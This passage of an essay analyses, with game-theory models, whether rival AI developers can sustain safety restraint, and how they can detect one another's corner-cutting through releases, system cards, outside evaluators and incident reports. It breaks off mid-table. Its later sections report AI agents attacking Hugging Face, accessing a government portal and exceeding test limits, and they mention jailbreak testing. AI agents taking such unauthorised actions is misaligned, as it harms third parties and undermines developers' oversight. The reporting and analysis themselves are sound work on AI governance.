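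*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rivalry between states, concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest because cooperation is better for everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, both firms would be better off pacing together, but racing is still each firm's best reply to a rival that races. Agreeing with the paper's argument therefore wouldn't be enough to stop them from racing.

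### Patience, safety progress and danger

With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect which range the firms are in, because it enters the values of pacing and racing in the same way and cancels out. If the hazard rises during a race, patience helps, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later on. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, and the discount rate r is 3. Halving r raises the effective hazard to about 1.26 and moves the firms from the middle range to the range where only pacing survives.

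Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth. At a constant hazard of 0.3, pacing first becomes possible when g reaches 0.7, and racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.85. If the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed, because racing firms pull away from the threshold only slowly.

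A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a safety measure can backfire if it makes unsafe models less dangerous without raising the threshold. Suppose a measure cuts the hazard from 0.9 to 0.3. Firms that had been pacing, and so faced no danger, would now prefer to race, and would face a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh can sometimes rule out more than permanent pacing. If

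r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

then every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold has both firms racing forever. With α = 2 and β = 1, the left side must exceed 5. The worked case with a hazard of 0.3 reaches only 3.3. Permanent pacing is impossible there too, but the theorem doesn't exclude partial restraint, such as taking turns to develop. Heavier discounting excludes it because a firm that lets its rival go first has to wait for its reward.

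In the middle range, if r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and waiting, and both earn more than they would by pacing. They run a risk of disaster throughout, so the arrangement they prefer may not protect everyone else.

### If the firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard, but real estimates vary widely. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from full-speed development as a main case and 25 percent as a lower one, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures don't all describe the same event or period, but they differ enough that two developers could easily disagree about the hazard.

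Suppose firm A believes the hazard is 1.2, firm B believes it is 0.3, and neither can convince the other. B expects 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races. A thinks this is disastrous, but if the firms are tied, A can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone. With B racing, A expects 0.31 from racing and 0.24 from pacing, so it races too, even though it believes the hazard is in the range where only pacing should survive.

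If A is ahead, it can delay the danger by pacing until B catches up. With a lead of 0.1, this gives A 0.2 units of safe time, after which it has to persuade B.

The firm that sees less danger needs persuading, which fits a model of a two-sided race by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. That outcome disappears when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

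Uncertainty can weaken restraint even if the firms agree about the odds. Suppose both think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2 and must choose a path without learning more. If they were sure the hazard was 0.6, the average, they could sustain pacing. But racing is worth 0.50 if the hazard is 0 and 0.3125 if it is 1.2, an average of 0.406, which is slightly more than pacing is worth. The chance of zero hazard favors racing more than the average hazard suggests, because that is when a racing firm survives to benefit from its growth.

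### A prize, more firms and other motives

Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that the real AI race has none either, and that customers can easily switch between AI products. If he is wrong and the leader can win a large prize, firms' desire to survive must outweigh a stronger incentive to race.

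Gan's model includes a prize, and a catastrophe at any of its three labs ruins them all. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research as it advances from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the share that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

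The labs race both because each ignores the risk it imposes on the other two and because each wants the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by only 2.5, but together with the ignored risk, that is enough to make the labs accept a 75 percent chance of ruin. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce racing at that speed, so the result isn't a prediction of how labs would behave. It does show that a prize can outweigh a very high chance of ruin even when the first to finish isn't certain to win it.

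Two features of the model make restraint harder to sustain than in Fudenberg and Koh's. The labs can't respond to one another's choices, which rules out trigger strategies. The danger ends when the labs finish, so racing shortens their exposure to it. A developer that expects very advanced AI to solve the safety problem might therefore see racing as a way to reduce risk.

Gan's setup also favours restraint because half of the hazard in its full-speed case comes from building a more capable model, and a pause stops that half immediately. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard depends only on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, so it continues during a pause.

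With two labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's contest is 53 percent. Adding labs gives each one more rivals to beat, and each counts a smaller share of the total harm from its own speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's setting, each added firm must also prefer pacing, because a single firm that doesn't can push the frontier above the threshold for everyone.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race to build artificial general intelligence even when they expect a negative payoff from achieving it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a disaster would hurt every firm, including those that didn't cause it. Staying out of the race therefore doesn't keep a firm safe.

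Their study also finds that a firm can sometimes get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to slower, safer development. In the other two models, this seems to work only under some conditions. When one lab in Gan's model cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm would be mistaken to promise to pace no matter what, because its rival could race and earn 0.42 instead of 0.40. Above the upper cutoff, the rival would pace too.

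Developers may also care about things other than profit. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that leaders of the top AI labs don't trust one another with the technology, and that each believes only they can handle it well. These beliefs can have opposite effects. If a firm dislikes its rival's progress more, β rises and the lower cutoff falls, so a mutual slowdown becomes easier to sustain. At β = 1.5, a hazard of 0.25 is enough. If a firm also values being the one that builds the technology more, α rises and so do both cutoffs.

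### Who pays for safety research?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at speed g even if both firms do nothing. In reality, developers do much of the safety research themselves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a lab that can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. In the main case, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability.

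A firm may not want to pay for research that helps its rival equally. In the worked case, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the value of pacing from 0.40 to 0.435 for each firm. If the research cost 0.05, it would be worthwhile for the two firms together, since they gain about 0.07, but neither would pay for it alone to gain 0.035. The firms would have to sustain both contributions to safety research and restraint on speed.

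Safety research may also need access to the most capable models. If it does, pausing capability research slows safety research too, and firms waiting for safety to catch up will wait longer. But a pause could also speed up safety research, since a firm that slows capability research can move staff and computers to safety work.

### Losses to everyone else

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. On the 30-year scale, a hazard of 0.3 is 1 percent a year, or a 26 percent chance of disaster over 30 years. Two profit-maximizing firms would accept that risk for 1.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

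Counting even a small part of the harm to outsiders would remove the firms' reason to race. If each firm treated a disaster as costing it another eight years of its profits at the time, racing would be worth no more than pacing, and a catastrophe that killed many people would do far more damage than that. An agreement among the firms wouldn't solve this problem, because they would still count only their own losses. Gan's coordinated labs also ignore outsiders' losses, so the 6 percent chance of catastrophe they settle on is only the level that is best for them.

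Charging firms before any disaster could make them count these losses, unlike liability for damage they could never cover. In this example, a charge of 8 percent of profits, collected while the frontier was above the safety threshold, would have the same effect as the extra eight-year loss. The regulator would have to know where the threshold was.

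## What if corner-cutting is seen late or only through noisy signs?

In the models so far, firms always find out what their rivals did. In the careful/hasty game, each learns the other's choice at the end of the period. In the main version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see the other's speed at every moment. A real developer might learn a year late that a rival skipped a test, never learn of it, or hear a false rumour.

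In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated secret price-cutting as the main threat to price-fixing agreements. A firm that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, and the records of old cartels include many agreements that collapsed this way. Stigler conceded that these records are biased, because cartels that controlled secret price-cutting were less likely to come to light. In his view, enforcing an agreement consists mostly of detecting breaches, because once rivals know about a price cut they match it, and the cut no longer pays.

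### How likely must detection be?

Suppose A deviates for one period, and B finds out with probability p before the next period begins. If B finds out, both firms are hasty forever. If it doesn't, it never learns of the deviation. A gains 5 now and, with probability p, loses 4 in every later period, which is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today. A therefore stays careful if

p × 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or p ≥ 5(1 − δ)/(4δ).

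The same condition rules out staying hasty until B notices, because A faces the same choice again in every period that B hasn't noticed.

In Stigler's formula, if each of n customers who get a secret discount has a probability q of letting a rival know, the chance that the rival hears from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 percent, that is 63 percent for 100 customers and almost 100 percent for 1,000. The last column below applies the formula to employees who know about a skipped test.

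| δ | Lowest chance of detection per period | Employees who must know, if each has a 1% chance of telling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 77 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 179 |

Patient firms can sustain restraint even when detection is poor. At δ = 0.9, a one-in-seven chance of detection per period is enough. The employee numbers are more doubtful, since the formula assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. Colleagues who share a manager and a confidentiality agreement may all keep quiet.

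Late detection weakens restraint in the same way as unlikely detection. With 10 percent interest and a 70 percent chance each year that the contest continues, rivals have about 15 months to respond to a deviation. If they need six months to act after detecting it, they must detect it within nine months.

Stigler expected firms with weak detection to settle for a weaker agreement, with prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating gained little. Developers could do the same with precautions that come in degrees. In the earlier example, where precautions at level e cost a firm e² and give its rival a benefit of e, the firms can sustain any common level up to

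pδ/(1 − δ + pδ).

At δ = 0.9, the firms can sustain the best level, 0.5, if p is at least 0.11. The most they can sustain falls to 0.31 if p is 0.05 and to 0.08 if p is 0.01.

They could also limit the agreement to precautions they can check, which was Stigler's other suggestion. In AI safety, though, the easiest precautions to check may not be the most important.

### Punishing bad luck

Firms often have to judge from circumstantial evidence. Stigler thought the basic sign of a secret price cut was that a rival won business it would not otherwise have got. He expected the culprit to deny it or "blame a disobedient subordinate", and noted that buyers often invent offers from other sellers. A developer might likewise suspect a rival whose model came out sooner than careful testing seemed to allow, though the rival could also have had a good idea or more chips.

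Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms can collude when evidence of cheating is noisy. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price could mean that somebody overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding.

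No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows bad luck. The firms know this but still fight, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no penalty and they would all do it. Once a price war has begun, competing is also each firm's best reply to the others. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars could be part of a working cartel, whereas economists had often taken them as evidence that firms kept trying to collude and failing.

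For the developers, suppose a public warning sign appears with probability f when both firms are careful and d when one deviates. They play haste forever once it appears. At δ = 0.9, a firm's expected total while restraint lasts, V, satisfies

V = 10 + 0.9[(1 − f)V + 60f].

This gives V − 60 = 4/(0.1 + 0.9f), the amount that a firm loses when the sign appears. A deviation gains 5 and raises the chance of that loss by d − f, so restraint holds if

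0.9(d − f)(V − 60) ≥ 5,

which simplifies to

d ≥ 0.139 + 2.25f.

The 0.139 is the detection requirement from the previous calculation, and the other term is the effect of false alarms. Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection by 2.25 points, because firms that expect a false alarm to end restraint have less to lose by breaking it.

A sign that appears 5 percent of the time under care and 50 percent under a deviation passes, since d only has to reach 25 percent. A sign that appears 20 percent of the time under care and 30 percent under a deviation fails, since d would have to reach 59 percent. More patience wouldn't make the second sign pass. The 0.139 shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1, but the sign would still have to be 2.25 times as likely after a deviation as under care, and it is only 1.5 times as likely. A shorter period of mutual haste wouldn't make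 it pass either.

Even the better sign produces a false alarm every 20 periods on average, with a 40 percent chance of at least one in the first ten. If the punishment is permanent haste, each firm expects a total of about 88 instead of 100. Under Green and Porter's fixed-length punishment, five periods of haste are just enough to deter a deviation here, and the expected total rises to about 94.

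Both firms would still skip tests in about one period out of five because of misleading signs, although neither had ever been the first to abandon restraint.

More evidence makes it easier to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) gives the example of a gambler who should lose 30 percent of rounds but loses 40 percent, and wonders whether the die is unfair. With a fair die, the gambler would lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8 percent of the time, at least 40 out of 100 about 2 percent of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 less than once in a billion tries.

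The developers could pool weak signs in the same way. With 20 independent signs per period, each appearing 20 percent of the time under care and 30 percent under a deviation, they could treat eight or more as a breach. They would then have false alarms 3 percent of the time and catch a deviation 23 percent of the time, just above the 21 percent they need. The difficult part is getting 20 independent signs, since 20 rumours about one rushed release may all come from the same person.

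### Signs that identify the culprit

In Green and Porter's model, a low price doesn't show which firm overproduced, so the firms can only punish everyone. If the evidence points to one firm, the others can punish that firm and keep their own precautions in place.

Suppose each firm has its own warning sign, which appears 20 percent of the time if the firm is careful and 30 percent if it is hasty. A firm whose sign appears must pay the other a fixed sum F at the start of the next period, and if it refuses, both firms are hasty forever. Haste raises a firm's chance of having to pay by 10 percentage points, so F deters it if 0.1δF is at least 5, the one-period gain from haste. A firm will pay F as long as it is no more than the loss from permanent haste, 4/(1 − δ). Some value of F meets both conditions if δ is at least 0.93.

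If this were a single sign shared by all the firms, they couldn't sustain restraint, however patient they were. With a separate sign for each firm, they can, and false alarms cost a careful firm nothing on average because it receives as much as it pays. But at δ = 0.95, the payment F is about 53, more than five periods' profit, and a firm short of cash might be unable to pay it.

In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general folk theorem for noisy public signals. Roughly, the theorem needs two things from the signals:

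- Each of a firm's actions must produce its own pattern of signals, which the firm couldn't imitate by mixing its other actions.
- A deviation by one firm must produce a different pattern from a deviation by another.

If the set of feasible payoffs also has full dimension, as in the 1986 theorem, sufficiently patient firms can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their minimax floors. This holds even if the signals are very noisy, as long as these differences exist, but firms that are only moderately patient still need good signals.

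A general fall in public trust in AI would not meet the second condition, because it could follow a lapse by any developer. An inspector's report on a named company could meet the condition.

### Signs that only one firm sees

Another advantage of public signs is that both firms know when the punishment starts. This is why Green and Porter assumed that all firms watch the same price. Without a shared signal, the firms can't tell whether they are supposed to be colluding or fighting.

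Suppose instead that A privately hears that B has skipped a test. If both firms are following their strategies, B has been careful, so A must conclude that the report is false. B doesn't know about the report and will be careful again next period. If A starts the punishment, B will see it as a deviation and respond with haste, so at δ = 0.9 A gets 15 + 54 = 69, compared with close to 100 if it ignores the report.

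A therefore ignores the report. But if A ignores all such reports, B can skip tests without risk, so the simple trigger strategy fails even if the private reports are quite accurate.

The firms could tell each other what they have seen. In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who publicly report their private signals. The strategies in these proofs have to give each player a reason to report honestly, which is a problem between competitors. Under the payment scheme above, for example, A would gain F by falsely reporting that B had committed a breach.

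### Why rare accidents are poor evidence

Suppose a serious accident happens with probability 0.1 percent per quarter if a developer is careful and 1 percent if it is hasty. An accident would then be strong evidence of haste, because it is ten times as likely under haste, well above the ratio of 2.25 that the firms need. But 99 percent of hasty quarters would pass without one.

At 10 percent annual interest, δ for a quarter is about 0.975, and for restraint to hold, the sign would have to appear at least 3.4 percent of the time after a deviation. Restraint that relied on a 1 percent accident rate would need a δ of at least 0.994. At that accident rate, a rival that saw a 10 percent chance that the developer was cutting corners would lower its estimate only to 9.9 percent after a quarter without an accident.

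A harsher punishment could make up for the rarity of accidents, but punishment by permanent haste lowers the deviator's payoff by only 4 per period. The worst accident is the least useful signal, because a disaster that ruined every firm would leave none to punish or be punished. Near misses are more common and could be better evidence, but a developer can often keep them secret.

### A lag before rivals find out

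Some deviations become visible once the resulting product is released. Fudenberg and Koh study this case in a version of their model of two firms that share a risk of disaster. Each firm develops models internally and deploys them after a fixed lag L. Its rival sees only the deployed models, which are also the only source of profits and danger.

Suppose both firms are pacing when one secretly starts to race. Its faster models reach the market after a time L, and its rival starts racing only at that point. The rival's faster models take another L to reach the market. By then the first firm has a capability lead of L(1 − g). Both firms are now developing at top speed, so the lead never shrinks.

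Let B(L) be the value of this deviation, counted from the day the deviator's faster models reach the market. With a constant hazard λ,

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + β(1 − g)), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term covers the time when the rival's deployed models are still advancing at the pacing speed, and the second covers everything afterwards. Between the two cutoffs from the earlier theorem, pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing. In the earlier worked case (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2), where pacing is worth 0.40, the longest tolerable lag is

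L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag | If one unit is 30 years | If one unit is one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 6 years | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10 years | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any | Any | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6 and a lag of 0.09, a firm is tempted to deviate if the lead it builds during the lag raises its profit by only about 4.5 percent for as long as the industry survives. Mutual racing is worth 0.385 at that hazard, so the firms lose little if the race starts. At a hazard of 0.9, mutual racing is worth only 0.345, and the lead would have to raise profit by about 36 percent to tempt them.

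The tolerable detection lag depends as much on the time scale as on the hazard. On the 30-year scale, even a lag of two and a half years would be tolerable at a hazard of 0.6. However, profits on that scale grow far more slowly than the AI industry has grown recently. On the one-year scale, two racing firms' profits grow about 2.7-fold a year, and the longest tolerable lag at the same hazard is one month. But on this scale the firms would have to value profits a year away at 5 percent of today's, which makes sense only if they expect the contest to end soon.

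Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator. Between the two cutoffs, this could make pacing possible. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so revealing more doesn't guarantee pacing.

### When firms can only stop once

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why two firms that both want to stop might find it hard to do so.

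In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. This removes the threat at the centre of the folk theorem, because a firm that has stopped can't punish its rival by racing again. A firm can only stop and hope that its rival follows. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends once both have stopped.

Firms can sustain restraint if they see each other stop immediately. The hazard may eventually exceed the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. From then on, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too. Each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will also stop, so no equilibrium takes the technology beyond that point.

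Now suppose the news that a firm has stopped takes a random time to reach its rival. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at rate 0.25. The hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Per unit of current profit, the outcomes are worth:

- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival never does.

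Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes at least 15 units of time to arrive on average. That is a long delay, since a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. Even with a 6 percent chance of the news arriving before disaster, a firm would do about as well by stopping first as by racing, because it values safety so much more than the race.

With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second, because the firm that does ends up slightly ahead. They may therefore keep racing for a while after both should have stopped. The expected delay is roughly proportional to the average time news takes to arrive, so it almost disappears when news is fast.

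### When faster news makes things worse

These results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a small or large chance that the rival is a "crazy type", which never stops whatever happens. A founder determined to build the technology at any cost would be an example. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If news takes two units of time on average, the example has these three zones:

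| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and are less likely to race forever the more trust they have |

In the top zone, the theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever. The bound is about 4 percent if each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational.

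These thresholds require very little trust because, in the example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The firms would need more trust if they lost more profit by stopping or thought the danger was smaller.

Faster news can undo an early stop. The next table shows the value of each choice for a firm that thinks its rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational.

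| Average time for news to arrive | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Wait for news, if a rational rival stops now | Stop first, if a rational rival waits for news | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news is slow, a firm that waits to learn whether its rival has stopped cutting corners may keep risking disaster long after the rival has stopped. The firm does better to stop at once, and two rational firms can stop together.

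When news takes one unit of time to arrive, waiting becomes the better choice. The firm can check that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, so it avoids the risk of being the only one to stop. But its rival reasons the same way, and one of them has to stop first. Stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing is worth 1.18, so neither stops.

When news takes half a unit to arrive, the rival would respond fast enough that stopping first is worth slightly more than racing. In this example, as news gets faster, stopping becomes impossible once the average wait falls below about 2.3 units, then possible again once it falls below about 0.56.

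The recovery is weak at first. With half a unit's delay and this little trust, the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90 percent. More trust would lower that bound much faster than quicker news would, because even with instant news, a firm won't stop first if it thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 5 percent.

Slow news isn't generally desirable. Faster news backfires only when trust is low, and only because the firms can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, threats to resume racing would matter again and might support stopping even earlier. Still, the example shows that modestly better monitoring between firms that distrust each other could lead each to wait for the other to stop.

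### Seeing capability and seeing precautions

A developer can learn how capable a rival's models are and how careful the rival is being. News about capability can intensify a race even if it is prompt and completely accurate.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to introduce a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each state can improve its chance of winning by giving up some safety. Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states cut corners to get ahead if they learn that their capabilities are close, but compete less if they learn that they are far apart.

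An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that the team with the slightest lead would certainly win, and suggested that information about rivals' capabilities was mostly dangerous. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) also let luck affect who wins. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, all but the closest rivals respond to public information by investing more in safety, and publishing capabilities often reduces the risk.

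The competitors in that model choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot punish each other. But the same two effects appear in the careful/hasty game when a deviation can win a lasting lead. At δ = 0.9, restraint held as long as the chance of winning the lead was below about 38 percent. Suppose the chance is 60 percent if the firms are close and 10 percent if they are far apart, and the firms think the two cases equally likely. If they don't know which is true, they put the chance at 35 percent and stay careful. If they learn that they are close, they put it at 60 percent and restraint fails.

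If the chance is 80 percent when the firms are close, the average is 45 percent, and the firms abandon restraint if they don't know whether they are close or far apart. Learning that they are far apart would then restore restraint.

News about precautions, by contrast, shows whether a rival has deviated, so it raises p in the detection calculation and reduces false alarms. A developer can also prove that it has run its tests without showing how good its next model is.

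Evidence of a breach is harder to separate from information about capability when the restraint is a limit on speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is itself the evidence, because a firm that is too far ahead must have raced. An inspector could still report only whether each firm was within the agreed limit, which would reveal a breach without letting two close rivals learn how close they were.

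## What can AI developers see of one another's precautions?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reported. To verify that, Anthropic would have to know how fast its rivals' models were improving. To judge whether rivals were being careful, it would also need their test results and some knowledge of their internal precautions, such as how long they test a model, how they monitor their own AI agents and whether they postpone training when a safeguard isn't ready. Developers can see some of one another's progress and test results, usually months late. Precautions are harder to see, although dropping them is the most direct way to deviate from restraint.

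### Signs visible from outside

| Sign | What it reveals | Delay | Can the firm fake or withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released models | Capability and behaviour | Often months after internal use begins | Hard to fake, but the firm chooses when to release |
| System cards and risk reports | Test results and safeguards, as the firm describes them | Weeks or months after the tests | It can omit results or misjudge them |
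| Safety policies | What the firm promises | None | It can rewrite or ignore them |
| Chips and data centres | A ceiling on the size of training runs | Often visible years ahead | Large sites are hard to hide, but their use isn't |
| Staff who leave or speak out | Sometimes the precautions themselves | Unpredictable | It can discourage them from talking |
| Incident reports | A safeguard that failed | Days to months | It can stay silent unless someone else notices |
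| Outside evaluations | Any of these things, depending on access | Often two or three months | It can limit access and redact findings |

Rivals can test a released model without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier AI, has done this with Chinese models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models conducted without the developers' involvement.

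In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well in tests of "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. By the time the results came out, both companies had released newer models. The tests also couldn't show how much care had gone into a model, since one that behaves well may have been tested for two weeks or two months.

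Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, and some also publish broader risk reports. Either can be wrong even if nobody lies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems speeding up AI research and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample. METR published its reviews of the August risk report in October and November, so an outside review typically arrives two or three months after the original. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for revealing a lot that Anthropic didn't have to reveal, but he assumed that the company hadn't silently left out the worst.

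Computing power is a poor guide for rivals to how fast a developer's models are improving. Anthropic's stock market filing gave figures for its computing contracts, but these don't show how much of the capacity goes to training. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

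Employees know the most about a developer's precautions. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If fear halves each employee's chance of telling, then in the earlier example at δ = 0.9, 30 people rather than 15 must know about a skipped test to sustain restraint.

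### The gap between internal and released models

Developers usually use a new model internally before they release it, so their products lag behind their best internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March. According to a summary of the report, none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. Publicly documented models had therefore caught up within about three months.

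That comparison was with the best models in the industry, so a company behind the leaders could still have had an internal model well ahead of its own products.

By autumn, Anthropic's internal models were clearly ahead of those it had released. During an 11-week investigation, METR learned of three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The oldest had finished training at least three months before METR published its findings on November 5.

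With these models included, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. At the faster pace, a three-month gap hides about as much progress as a six-month gap did before. On the one-year scale of Fudenberg and Koh's lag model, three months is long enough to make secret racing worthwhile at some levels of danger.

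A long gap doesn't prove that a firm is racing, though. A developer that holds a model back for three months of extra testing has the same gap as one that secretly trains the next model as fast as it can. To tell them apart, a rival would have to know what each developer did during those months.

### How long did two incidents take to come out?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR published an account by outside investigators on August 26, which was 44 days after the attack ended.

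Rivals learned from Hugging Face's first announcement that an attack had happened, but not whose lapse it was, and a firm can't punish a lapse without knowing who was responsible. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), even the August account came from investigators who spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers.

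The second incident, access to an Australian government portal, happened in June and became public in September, between two and four months later.

Both delays are under the nine-month limit for sustaining restraint in the earlier example, where rivals needed six months to act. But they come only from incidents that became public. Stigler's warning about cartel records applies here too, since nobody can time the disclosure of an incident that stays secret. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, two well-known cases are weak evidence of the usual delay.

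A developer has a harder time keeping an incident quiet when outsiders notice it. Hugging Face could report the July breach because it was the victim. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents that two of its external testing partners had identified, in which its models had exceeded the intended limits of a test. But when a developer skips a test and nobody is harmed, there is no victim to report it.

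### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

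On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four narrower arrangements.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Limits on what rivals learn |
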